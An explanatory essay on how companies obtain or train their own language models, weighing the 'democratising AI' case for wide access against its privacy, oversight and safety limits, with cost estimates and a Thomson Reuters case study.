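# Companies training their own language models: the case for wider access, and what it means for privacy, oversight and safety

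## The ways a company can have its own language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, as do the programs companies use to summarise contracts, answer customers and write software. Many companies rent such a model from a large AI laboratory. Others say they have their own, which can mean several different things.

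A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its input by to produce an answer. Small models have a few hundred million weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. For most practical purposes the file of weights is the model, so anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model. Anyone else who wants to use it has to send their text to someone who has the file.

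Training sets the weights. In pre-training, the first and costliest stage, the weights start out random and the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text, often trillions of tokens. At each position the model gives some probability to the token that in fact comes next, and the training software nudges the weights in the direction that would have made that probability higher. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to make small is

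$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where x<sub>t</sub> is the token at position t and x<sub><t</sub> is everything before it. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum; a token at one in a hundred adds 4.6. Whatever helps with the guess, be it grammar, facts or the usual shape of a court judgment, ends up in the weights.

A model that has only been pre-trained may well answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes it usable. Developers train it on examples of good answers or on pairs of answers with the better one marked, or they have it attempt tasks and reward the successes (reinforcement learning). Most of a model's training to refuse harmful requests also happens at this stage. These refusals, along with filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of use, make up the model's safeguards.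 Fine-tuning, a looser term, means training an existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples for a particular use.

### Seven routes, from renting to building

Calder Mutual is an invented insurer that sells home and motor cover. It has thirty years of claims files, surveyors' reports and old policy wordings. It wants a program that reads a new claim and drafts an assessment for a human handler to check.

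The quickest way to start is to rent a model. Calder's software sends each claim, with a page of instructions, to a provider's interface (an API), which returns a draft. Calder has no access to the weights, and the provider decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, but it may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons.

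A rented model was not trained on Calder's policy wordings. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes as the default for companies whose model must answer questions about their own documents. Calder cuts its documents into chunks, and a second, smaller model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a claim arrives, the software finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to the claim's and pastes them into the prompt. This does not change the model's weights. Calder can also keep the archive in-house, but the provider receives every passage the search finds.

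Some providers also offer fine-tuning. Calder would upload, say, two thousand old claims with the assessments that its best handlers wrote, and the provider would train an adapted copy of its model and keep it. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026 it has been closed to organisations that had not used it before, so Calder could not begin there now, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs either. Models already fine-tuned will remain available only until OpenAI retires the model they were built on. For those built on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, that date is 14 January 2027, three months after the notice. Jonathan Frankle, chief scientist of MosaicML, a firm that sold custom model training, described this sort of dependence in June 2023. In *Your Model, Your Weights with MosaicML's Abhi Venigalla and Jonathan Frankle*, an episode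 of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that his customers kept their weights, while an API customer could only "rent their own model forever".

The remaining routes give Calder its own copy of the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the training data and code. The developer cannot recall a copy once it has been downloaded. Calder can run the model unchanged on its own servers, with or without retrieval, so no claim has to leave the company.

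Calder can also fine-tune that copy cheaply. The common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can correct it by training two smaller matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers and multiply to produce a matrix of the original size. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, LoRA cuts the number of trainable values by a factor of a hundred to a thousand with a small loss in quality.

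Continued pre-training goes further. Calder would take an existing model as its base and resume next-token training on a large body of insurance text, usually updating all the weights. It would then do its own post-training. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, did this in 2026 with an open-weight model from the Chinese Qwen family. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes a run on 200 billion tokens followed by several rounds of preference training and reinforcement learning.

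Calder's most extreme option is to pre-train a model from scratch. It would then choose every document, and some evidence suggests this improves quality as well as control. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) found that models trained on specialist text early, during pre-training, kept an advantage that later training did not make up. But if Calder's archive held two million claims of 2,000 tokens each, it would total four billion tokens, far too few for a general model. Frankle warned in the same interview that a model trained only on internal documents would have a very limited understanding of the world. Calder would have to add hundreds of billions of tokens of public text. Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build*, a newsletter piece that generally favors company-owned models, considers pre-training plausible only for a firm with distinctive data, a workload worth repeating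 and a team to maintain the model. Its best example, from the monitoring company Datadog, is a model that predicts series of measurements, not a language model.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the company's data | Who chose the training data | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a rented model | Provider | Provider, in every prompt | Provider | Provider |
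| Rented model with retrieval | Provider | Provider, but only the prompts and the passages retrieved | Provider | Provider; the company controls the document store |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | Provider, including the adapted copy | Provider, both training examples and prompts | Provider, plus the company's examples | Provider |
| Open-weight model, unchanged | Company, like anyone else who downloads it | Company and any cloud host it uses | Original developer | Company, for its own copy |
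| Open-weight model, fine-tuned | Company | Company and any cloud host | Original developer, plus the company's examples | Company |
| Continued pre-training and post-training | Company | Company, any cloud host and any contractor that prepares the data | Original developer for the base model; company for everything after | Company |
| Pre-training from scratch | Company | Company, any cloud host and any contractor | Company, though usually with much public text | Company |

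The large step in the table is between the third row and the fourth, where the company gets the model's weights, and it requires no training. The training data column changes much more gradually, and in every row but the last, someone else chose most of the data.

### Retrieval or training

Calder could get its policy wordings into the answers by retrieval or by training. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. With retrieval, if Calder changes its flood exclusion on Monday, the document store can have the new clause by that afternoon, and the handler can see which clause the draft relied on. But retrieval depends on the search, so if the search fetches the 2019 wording for a 2026 policy, the model will quote the outdated wording.

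In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on facts that could not have been in the models' training data. They wrote more than 10,000 four-option questions about events of 2024, each needing two or more facts, and tested three older open-weight models of about seven billion weights. The models alone scored 28% to 33%, where guessing would score 25%. With continued pre-training on articles about the events, they scored 32% to 39%; with retrieval of four passages per question, they scored 65% to 75%. Supervised fine-tuning on other questions about the same body of events gave the highest scores, 81% to 88%.

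Neither end of that ranking transfers easily to Calder. The fine-tuned models were trained on the test's format, with an added component used only to pick an option, and Yang and colleagues note that such training makes it hard to separate knowledge from familiarity with the test. The continued pre-training was light, applying LoRA to a small part of each model, so it is weak evidence about a run that updates every weight over billions of tokens. The retrieval result seems the most reliable of the three.

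Retrieval is not always the better choice, though. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared a general model of four billion weights with a medically fine-tuned counterpart, each with and without passages from a textbook-style collection. The medical training helped significantly on US licensing-exam questions, but the passages did not significantly help either model. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that the software firm C3 AI got a pass rate of 11% from retrieval alone on coding tasks in its in-house system, which appears nowhere in public training data. Adding agents and tools raised the best commercial models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes.

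Retrieval may suit questions that a passage can answer, while training may suit skills that no single passage contains. A model can look up what Calder's policy 4471 pays for a burst pipe, but it can't look up whether a surveyor's report reads like those that preceded a disputed claim. A company that wants a model to handle both kinds of question will probably train one and give it retrieval as well.

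### Catastrophic forgetting

Training on new text can erase a model's old abilities. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* traces its study back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. It happens because the same weights serve every task. If Calder trains only on claims files, the sum that training reduces covers only those files. Training can then ruin the model's Spanish while improving its predictions of a surveyor's next word, because the loss of Spanish doesn't increase the sum.

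Chen and colleagues describe the damage in today's large models as a slow erosion of particular abilities, seldom a collapse. The erosion is hard to detect, which arguably makes it worse than a collapse for a company that tests a model only on its own use. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters first tried simple LoRA fine-tuning and saw the targeted tasks improve while other abilities deteriorated. For this reason, the company later left out supervised fine-tuning as a separate stage. Supervised fine-tuning scored highest on the questions about 2024, but the test didn't measure which other abilities the models had lost.

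The standard defence against forgetting is replay, which means mixing the company's own text with general text of the kind the model was trained on before. In a controlled experiment with invented biographies, *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when replay was only 10% of the mixture. Thomson Reuters used far more, roughly one third of its 200 billion tokens. Roughly another third was company documents, and the rest was synthetic text that a model had written by rephrasing those documents.

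Even that did not suffice, in part because the company had started from a model with its post-training already done, and continued pre-training wears away post-trained skills first. Chen and colleagues tried gentler training: LoRA, smaller steps, shorter runs. Each saved general ability and gave up about as much of the legal specialisation. Merging worked better. They trained hard, then took a weighted average of the weights before and after,

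$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-a)\,W_{\text{before}} + a\,W_{\text{after}}$$

and found that strong training with a small *a* beat the gentle runs on both counts. After every stage, the larger model's average on legal tests stood at 78.4 against 73.3 for its base model. Its coding score had slipped from 43.9 to 39.9, which a law publisher can live with. Calder would have to find out for itself which losses it could live with, and that takes tests of things it does not plan to use the model for.

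### Where fine-tuning stops

The seven routes lie on a continuum. Frankle told The Cognitive Revolution that he hated the word "fine-tuning" because customers would arrive wanting to fine-tune on 200 billion tokens, and "there's nothing fine about that". He considered it as hardcore as pre-training. His colleague Abhi Venigalla gave the technical reason the two are hard to separate. Fine-tuning once meant adding a new output component to a model and training it for a new task. Now pre-training and fine-tuning often train the same weights to predict the next token, and only the text differs.

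An outsider can therefore learn little from the label. It is more useful to ask how many tokens were used in training, which weights changed and what the model was beforehand. Another measure is computation, counted in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). *thomson 1.0 small*, Thomson Reuters' published description of the smaller of its two models, gives 1.63 × 10²³ FLOP for training. A LoRA run on Calder's two thousand claims would need a tiny fraction of that, yet a company could describe either in a press release as training its own model.

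In 2023, a company having "its own language model" often meant training one from scratch. MosaicML had built its business on models trained this way and was only then adding ready-made models as starting points. By October 2026, Lorica found that the companies he looked at generally tested several open models on their own work, picked one and built on it, rather than pre-training a general model. Chen and colleagues defend this as a position on a "sovereignty spectrum", and argue that after a few generations, each built on the company's previous model, the dependence on the original open model will matter little. They also concede that a company has no control over the data used to train the open-weight model it starts from. Calder, for example, could know every claims file used in its own training run and still not know what its base model was trained on.

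## The argument for letting every company train its own model

Firms that sell custom model training often say they aim to democratise AI. In June 2023 Databricks, which stores and analyses data for large companies, agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion in stock. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said the two could "democratize A.I. even more" by joining forces, as Beltran reported in *Databricks says it’s buying MosaicML in a bid to ‘democratize A.I.’* (2023). Whether they could depends on what "democratize" means, and people use the word in several senses.

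### Four senses of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the term. Democratising use means making AI products easier for more people to get and operate. Democratising development means letting more people help design and build AI systems. Democratising profits means sharing the money AI earns beyond the firms that control it. Democratising governance means giving people affected by AI some influence over who may build, release and use it.

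Each of these can grow without the others. Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application widens use, but drafting letters with it brings a clerk no closer to building a model. A laboratory that signed the proposed Windfall Clause would have to give away a meaningful share of its profits in any year when they exceeded, say, 1% of the world's economic output, but it could still keep its model weights secret. On governance, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early steps. Both companies asked members of the public how AI systems should behave, but taking part did not give anyone a copy of a model.

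Development can spread even against the developer's wishes. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers case by case, to prevent misuse. About a week later someone leaked them, and anyone could then build on the model, whether or not Meta or the public approved.

The senses of "democratic" can also conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having such a tool, but someone could use it to find new toxins. If the public decided that only licensed researchers should run these tools, their governance would become more democratic and their use less democratic, though everyone could still get the medicines.

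For this reason Seger and colleagues rank governance above the rest. They think access is good only when it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and that anyone who just means "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility". An advocate of open models could reply that this assumes a working democratic procedure for decisions about AI, and that until there is one, spreading the ability to build may be the best available check on a few powerful firms. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, argued roughly this when he objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But his remedy was for Stability to publish its own models, which was also a decision that nobody outside the company had voted on. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) says the point of democratic governance is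 to reduce unilateral decisions. If a thousand companies each train a model as they see fit, they add to the number of unilateral decisions, though each one matters less than a decision by OpenAI.

Researchers are not much more careful than companies in how they use the word "democratisation". *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that, among papers on language processing and machine learning that use the term, 59% did not say how democratisation would be achieved and 75% did not say what it was for. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that in practice the word means "merely broad access to usage for businesses". It calls the democratisation of large language models illusory, because building one takes so much effort that users can only lease access while the owner keeps control. MosaicML's founders also objected to leasing, but they thought companies could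 build their own models with less effort than this suggests.

### MosaicML's case

In 2020 Naveen Rao, a technology executive, read a paper by Frankle and Michael Carbin of MIT on shrinking neural networks without losing performance, and wrote to them proposing a company. According to MIT EECS's *Helping nonexperts build advanced generative AI models*, the founders, who also included Hanlin Tang, combined 17 small changes to the usual training procedure and trained an image classifier four times faster. Frankle had a personal reason to care about access and ask, "Why can't we all participate?" As a doctoral student he had no GPUs, the chips used for training, while his friends did.

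MosaicML made its case for wider access to training language models in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. In *Mosaic LLMs*, Venigalla and Li complained that all but a few organisations had to rent models from providers that "charge a premium for inference and impose content restrictions". They imagined millions of models trained for different purposes, such as a healthcare organisation's model trained on medical journals instead of Reddit. They wanted any business, researcher or student to be able to train one, and estimated that matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would cost about $450,000.

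Frankle told The Cognitive Revolution that large companies came to MosaicML for customisation, control and cost.

Part of the case for customisation was the amount of data customers had. Some arrived with several hundred billion tokens and a few with more than a trillion, which is too much to turn into pairs of example inputs and outputs. Others also wanted to choose the public text in the training data, for instance to include a little more code, and MosaicML offered them something like a menu. Frankle said that a company renting a model has to hope the training data doesn't contain whatever the company is worried about.

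Rao used "control" to mean possession of the data and the model. MosaicML could train a model inside the customer's own cloud account or on the customer's premises, so the data stayed there. The customer could then move the model's weights to another supplier or publish them. Rao made the same promise in SiliconANGLE's *MosaicML launches Inference to reduce enterprise generative AI deployment costs* (2023), saying of a customer's model, "We claim no ownership of that."

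Frankle argued that training a model of three billion weights for one field was often cheaper than fine-tuning a gigantic general one. Venigalla described another group of customers who had built successful products on rented models and, now that they had many users, wanted smaller models that would cost less to run.

A company that trained its own model could still rent access to others. Frankle called the choice between GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and a model of one's own "a false dichotomy". His customers used GPT-4 where it worked well and their rules allowed it, and their own models where the data was too sensitive or the task depended on internal processes that weren't covered in GPT-4's training data. He held much the same view in 2026, telling Hiner in *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in* that customers should be able to choose among open-source, closed-source and custom models.

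The practical case therefore supports companies training their own models for some tasks, but not for all of them. Calder Mutual might have good reason to train a model for claims but none to train one for press releases. It would then remain a customer of the laboratory it wanted independence from, because it would still need a model for press releases.

### Openness as a safety measure

Customisation, control and cost are benefits to the customer. Ghodsi and Rao argued at a conference on 15 November 2023 that wide access would also make AI safer for everyone else (Newcomer, *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak*, 2023). The US government had recently issued an executive order on AI, and Ghodsi said that many countries were discussing a ban on open-source language models, an idea he called "horrendous".

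Ghodsi said that engineers know how they built these models but not why they work. He asked whether the way to find out was to have "two companies that have two secret models" or to let laboratories around the world study them. Rao went further, saying that closing models off would "ensure the thing that you were trying to prevent". He reasoned that nobody can yet predict how models will cause harm, so people will learn this by building things, releasing them and fixing what goes wrong. He said this takes "many minds", in universities and many companies, and that restrictions leave fewer people working on the problem.

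A catastrophe might arrive before the many people working on models were ready for it. Both men answered that cost would delay it. Training GPT-4 took a great deal of money and time, and a better model would take more, so a model could not easily train its own successors. They conceded that this would change if a GPT-4 cost one cent to train, because a program could then train models in a loop, keep the best and start again. They did not fully agree on the size of the risk, but both thought the 20% chance that the interviewer attributed to Anthropic's Dario Amodei was far too high. Rao would rather people worried about threats that already exist, such as disinformation and robots that injure workers.

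The cost argument fits poorly with MosaicML's business of making training cheaper, and Venigalla and Li had promised to keep cutting the price. A defender could say that the cheap models are not the dangerous ones, and that an insurer's three-billion-parameter model is no threat to anyone. That answer is fair for a company that trains from scratch, but much weaker for one that starts from a large open-weight model, because it gets abilities that someone else paid for.

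In autumn 2023, more than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which makes the "many minds" argument without promoting a product. The signatories held that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They acknowledged that malicious people can abuse open models and that "ill-equipped developers" can deploy them, but replied that the same is true of proprietary models. Critics doubt that the lesson of ordinary software applies to language models, because a programmer can usually patch a bug, while a harmful ability in a model may have no simple fix.

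### The argument in five premises

Put together, these statements support the conclusion that every organisation should be able to train and own a language model. Nobody at MosaicML or Databricks set the argument out step by step, but it seems to need these premises:

1. Many organisations can afford to train a useful model.
2. Training a model in-house keeps a company's data private.
3. A company that holds the weights can oversee its model better than a customer can oversee a rented one.
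4. AI is safer with many developers than with a few.
5. Each owner can keep its model as safe as a large laboratory would.

The advocates stated the first four in some form but not the fifth, which may matter most to people outside the company.

Training is only part of the cost of a company's own model. The company also has to pay people to clean the data, test the model and keep it running, and after a while it has to pay these costs again. In an onstage conversation in 2023, Ghodsi and Rao's side estimated that a foundation model had six months, eight months or "maybe a year" before better methods made it irrelevant. The finished model also has to be worth more to the company than any model it could rent for the same money by then.

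The privacy premise holds only if every party that handles the data, including the cloud host, is trustworthy. The finished model must also not repeat confidential passages to people who shouldn't see them. Finally, renting a model must be less private than training one, and executives were still disputing that in 2026.

Oversight is a harder case, because a company can have a model's weights without understanding them. Frankle himself said in dbt Labs' *Navigating AI Complexity (w/ Jonathan Frankle of MosaicML)* that "everything we think we know about neural networks is probably wrong", and that it may be impossible to know what happens inside them. If he is right, Calder's engineers could study their model's weights for a year and not find out why it undervalues flood damage. But they could keep the model unchanged and rerun a disputed claim on the exact version that first assessed it.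 A customer who rents a model can do that only while the provider keeps that version available. The premise is therefore plausible if oversight means keeping and testing a model, but doubtful if it requires understanding how the model works.

The premise about many developers conflates many people examining the same public model with many companies each building a private one. Ghodsi, Rao and the signatories of the joint statement mostly defended the first, while MosaicML mostly sold the second. If Calder trains on its claims files, it can hardly publish the weights, because they might reveal what the files contain. Its model would then be more closed than GPT-4, which outsiders could at least query. A company that trains on confidential data will nearly always choose privacy over public scrutiny. Calder would still benefit from what outsiders discover about the open model it started from,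 but they would learn very little from Calder.

To keep a model as safe as a large laboratory would, a company needs working safeguards, people who know how to test them and a reason to spend money on both. Venigalla and Li listed providers' content restrictions among the drawbacks of renting a model. These restrictions may well obstruct a hospital or a crime novelist, but some are meant to protect third parties. When Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, suggested that most of MosaicML's clients were not yet red teaming their models, meaning deliberately trying to make them misbehave, Frankle replied that he saw red teaming as a service the company was going to provide. He added that his team helped customers evaluate models carefully, but he would not promise an evaluation product.

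By 2026 he was thinking about agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself. He told Hiner that an agent with the same permissions as an employee can do strange things that no employee would have the time or creativity to do. He said of governing them, "I won't promise we have the answer." His remark suggests that a company cannot simply buy a way to govern agents along with the training. It is not evidence that companies with their own models do worse than the large laboratories, which have not solved this problem either.

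### If owners are less safe than laboratories

Even if the fifth premise is false and most companies run their models less safely than a large laboratory would, the argument can still hold for the company that owns the model. Calder's model drafts assessments, a handler checks each one, and nobody outside the company can use the model. Frankle told dbt Labs that the best uses were those where text takes a lot of work to write and little to check, with a human in the loop whenever something is at stake. A company that follows this advice may not need a laboratory's safeguards and may sensibly accept somewhat more risk in exchange for privacy or a lower bill.

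The effect on the public depends on whether each company is as safe as a laboratory. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four laboratories each serve a quarter of all users, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that harms all of its own users. On average, 1% of users are harmed each year. If a thousand companies divided the same users equally and each was exactly as safe as a laboratory, the average would still be 1%, but the harm would come in many small failures instead of rare large ones. That would be an improvement if large failures are disproportionately bad. If each company were five times as likely to fail as a laboratory, the average would rise to 5%.

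Some harms, however, do not depend on how many users a model has. For example, one person might use a capable model to help make a toxin. If each model has a 1% chance per year of leading to such an event, four models would lead to an average of 0.04 events a year and a thousand would lead to ten. To keep the total at 0.04, each of the thousand owners would have to be 250 times as safe as a laboratory, so the premise would be too weak to support the argument even if it were true. This applies only to models that are capable enough to help and accessible to someone who would misuse them. Calder's claims model probably meets neither condition.

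The advocates' best reply is that the laboratories' 1% risk is not fixed. If many developers look for better safeguards, and what they find reaches companies that did none of the research, everyone's risk could fall. Having many developers would then make up for the weakness of each. This could happen, but only if the discoveries spread at least as fast as the models do.

Without the fifth premise, it still seems reasonable that many companies should be able to train models for limited uses, but it no longer follows that every company should be able to train any model for any use. Seger and colleagues point out that there are many arrangements between complete openness and complete secrecy, such as access for approved users or through a hosted service.

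### Benefits to the owner and to the public

The language of democratisation can blur the difference between a benefit to the company that owns a model and a benefit to everyone. Announcing the sale, Databricks (2023) quoted Rao's hope for a world in which everyone could train models "imbued with their own opinions and viewpoints". The owner gets the privacy, the lower bill and a model that no supplier can withdraw. Honest customers may pay lower premiums if Calder's model improves fraud detection. But if the model predicts which claimants are likely to accept a low first offer, Calder gains at their expense, and there is no outside provider whose terms of use might forbid this.

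One of the more obvious public benefits is wider language coverage. Frankle reported great demand for models in particular pairs of languages, including languages he would not have chosen for a general model. People who speak them gain a model that a large laboratory might never have built. More suppliers should also mean more competition. The scientific benefit depends on publication, so a company that keeps its model private contributes much less to science than one of Frankle's fellow students would have.

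Frankle has also described a harm to the public. He told Ross Teixeira of The Markup in 2024 that he was less concerned about AI helping someone to create a new bioweapon than about the "mundane, boring stuff". His example was police use of advanced biometrics, which make it easy to track people. "That's something that really eats me up," he said. A police force with such a model would have the customisation and control that MosaicML promised, and the harm would fall on the people it tracked.

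### Commercial interests

Most of the people who made this case had a commercial interest in it. MosaicML sold model training and the computing time for it. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of Databricks, which bought MosaicML, recalled on stage that MosaicML's annual recurring revenue had grown from $1 million in January 2023 to $20 million by the time of the deal. When he announced the purchase, he saw an opportunity to "democratize AI and make the Lakehouse", a Databricks product, "the best place" to build models.

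The laboratories have interests too. On stage, the Databricks side mocked companies that announce they are building something very dangerous and then ask governments to regulate them. In the summer of 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for independent testing before release and for a body that could restrict access to the riskiest systems. Nolan (2026) reported in *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* that critics object because large laboratories already have the lawyers and compliance staff for such reviews, so the rules could protect them from start-ups and open-source developers. Even the less commercial documents have some industry ties. The signatories of the joint statement include staff of Meta and Mistral, which release open models, and one of the five people who wrote *Democratising AI* worked at Google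 DeepMind.

MosaicML's pitch now has many successors. In March 2026 the French developer Mistral launched a training system for companies under the slogan "Build your own frontier models" (Mistral AI, *Mistral Forge*). Thinking Machines, an American start-up, gives away the weights of its model Inkling and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), plans to earn its money from a fine-tuning service. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, said at Davos that a company is sovereign when it can put its implicit knowledge into the weights of its own models (heise online, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*). He ranked the location of the data centre as the least important factor.

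Nadella's company, Microsoft, rents out data centres, so it may gain when other companies train their own models. Javaid Sofi, writing in ProMarket, describes this as an old business strategy: if customers buy two products together, the seller of one gains when the other becomes cheap. When companies can swap one model for another, model developers can no longer charge a premium, and the money moves to cloud services, which Microsoft sells whichever model customers choose. A company that builds its data and training systems in one cloud may also find it hard to leave. After a two-year investigation, the UK's competition regulator concluded that technical barriers, fees for moving data out and software licensing lock customers in. This lock-in limits the control that Frankle promised, because a customer who trained in its own cloud account owned the weights but still rented the machines. Sofi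 still thinks Nadella's advice is worth taking, if companies are as careful about depending on a cloud provider as Nadella wants them to be about depending on a model developer.

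## What training costs and who can do it

The case for company-owned models assumes that many organisations can afford to train a useful one. In 2022 MosaicML offered to match GPT-3 for about $450,000. In August 2026 Thomson Reuters launched a model that competes with those of the large laboratories, and its final training run cost about the same. But the whole project cost Thomson Reuters about $40 million, so whether the assumption holds depends on which costs are counted and what the company already had.

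### The arithmetic of a training run

Developers estimate the computation in a training run with a short rule:

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is the total training compute in FLOP. Predicting a token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight.

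For a model of 7 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens, the rule gives 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The A100, Nvidia's main training chip in 2022, can do at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and real runs fall well short of that. Venigalla and Li reported that MosaicML regularly got 40% or more of the maximum. At 40% the run would take about 93,000 chip-hours, and at 50% about 75,000. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs between $150,000 and $190,000.

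In May 2023 MosaicML released MPT-7B, a model of about 7 billion weights that it had trained on 1 trillion tokens. The training run used 440 A100 chips for nine and a half days, or about 100,000 chip-hours, and MosaicML put the cost at roughly $200,000.

Smaller jobs cost far less. Fine-tuning a model of this size on two thousand of Calder Mutual's old claims, at 2,000 tokens each, would take a single A100 less than half an hour per pass. Continued pre-training on the company's whole archive of four billion tokens would take about 370 chip-hours and cost about $750, probably less than the staff time spent in meetings to approve the project.

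The rule leaves out the people who collect and clean the text, and the runs that fail. It also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model has to generate many long answers before it can learn from them.

### What MosaicML and Databricks could build

MosaicML's 2022 price relied on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had published that year. The law implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Venigalla and Li proposed a model with 30 billion weights trained on 610 billion tokens, which needed 65% less computation. The law predicted an average loss per token (the quantity that training reduces) of 2.071 for their recipe and 2.078 for GPT-3's. They based their claim of "GPT-3 quality" only on that prediction, since they had not yet finished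 training the model.

In March 2024 Databricks, by then MosaicML's owner, released DBRX, which it had trained from scratch for about $10 million. DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for any one token (36 billion of 132 billion). For such models, N in the rule is the number of weights used per token. DBRX was trained on 12 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times the compute of the 2022 recipe. Databricks reported that DBRX beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and the leading open models of the day, but Meta's Llama 3 overtook it within a month.

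Both are now far behind the best models. GPT-3 came out in 2020, so a model that only matches it is six years behind. DBRX fell short of GPT-4 on most tests when GPT-4 was already a year old, so it is at least three and a half years behind the best models of late 2026. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A company that bought MosaicML's 2022 offer today would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for a model worse than a free one that runs on a gaming computer.

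### Thomson Reuters: the run and the project

Thomson Reuters avoided this by starting from a model that was already good. The larger of its two models is built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion weights. Chen and colleagues rate Qwen3.5 as broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025. In its launch announcement, the company mentioned only "a strong open-source foundation", but its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, named Qwen in an interview, according to *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen* (Constantin, 2026).

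The team had more than 19 trillion tokens of public and company text to choose from. DatologyAI, a firm that specialises in selecting training data, helped it cut this to 200 billion. The final run took three weeks and used 87,842 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which are two generations newer than the A100. Chen and colleagues put the cost at under $450,000, or at most about $5 per chip-hour.

More than half of those chip-hours went on reinforcement learning, including time on the chips that ran other models to grade the answers. Continued pre-training on the 200 billion tokens took only about 36,000 chip-hours. Even for that stage, the rule would have given an estimate about six times too low. Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion weights per token, so one pass through the data needs about 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would take about 6,300 chip-hours at 40% of the B200's maximum speed.

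Chen and colleagues estimate 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP for this stage, twelve times the rule's figure. They multiplied the chips' running time by the chips' maximum speed and an estimated utilisation of 85%. The chips were probably busy for most of that time, but much of their work was probably not arithmetic that the rule counts. For example, they also had to move data between one another. A company planning a similar project should therefore budget from measured chip-hours. The choice of method could also affect whether a project crosses a legal threshold set in FLOP.

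The final run accounts for about 1% of the $40 million. The total also covers staff, experts' pay, outside vendors and all the other computing over two years, and Chen and colleagues say that most of it went on reusable research, engineering and experiments. Lorica counted roughly 30 scientists and engineers in the core team, some of whom joined when Thomson Reuters bought the start-up Safe Sign in 2024. If each cost $400,000 a year, which is a guess, the team would have cost $24 million over the two years.

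The team had to experiment because nobody could have known the right settings in advance. To decide how hard to train on legal text, it tried four learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) with four amounts of text. It then merged each result with the earlier model in various proportions and put the merged models through post-training. Hron told reporters that the company had also replaced the starting model close to half a dozen times as better ones appeared, according to LawNext's *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM Trained on Westlaw* (2026).

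The company also drew on subject experts. Lorica reports that it could call on more than 3,000 legal and tax specialists, and Thomson Reuters (2026) says that hundreds took part. They helped decide what the model should learn, wrote model answers, and compared its work with that of rival models in blind tests. They also put together more than 11,000 test items. Without these, the company would have struggled to tell whether the model was getting better at law or only more confident.

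The $40 million doesn't include the cost of the company's legal databases, the most valuable part of the project. They took decades to build, and the company paid for them long before anyone wanted to train a model on them. A newcomer with $40 million and no such archive could not have repeated the project.

An established team, though, should be able to repeat the work for much less. Chen and colleagues finished their models three months after their first experiments with Qwen3.5, and they expect later rounds to go faster. The $450,000 figure is therefore too low for a company's first model, and $40 million is too high once it has trained several.

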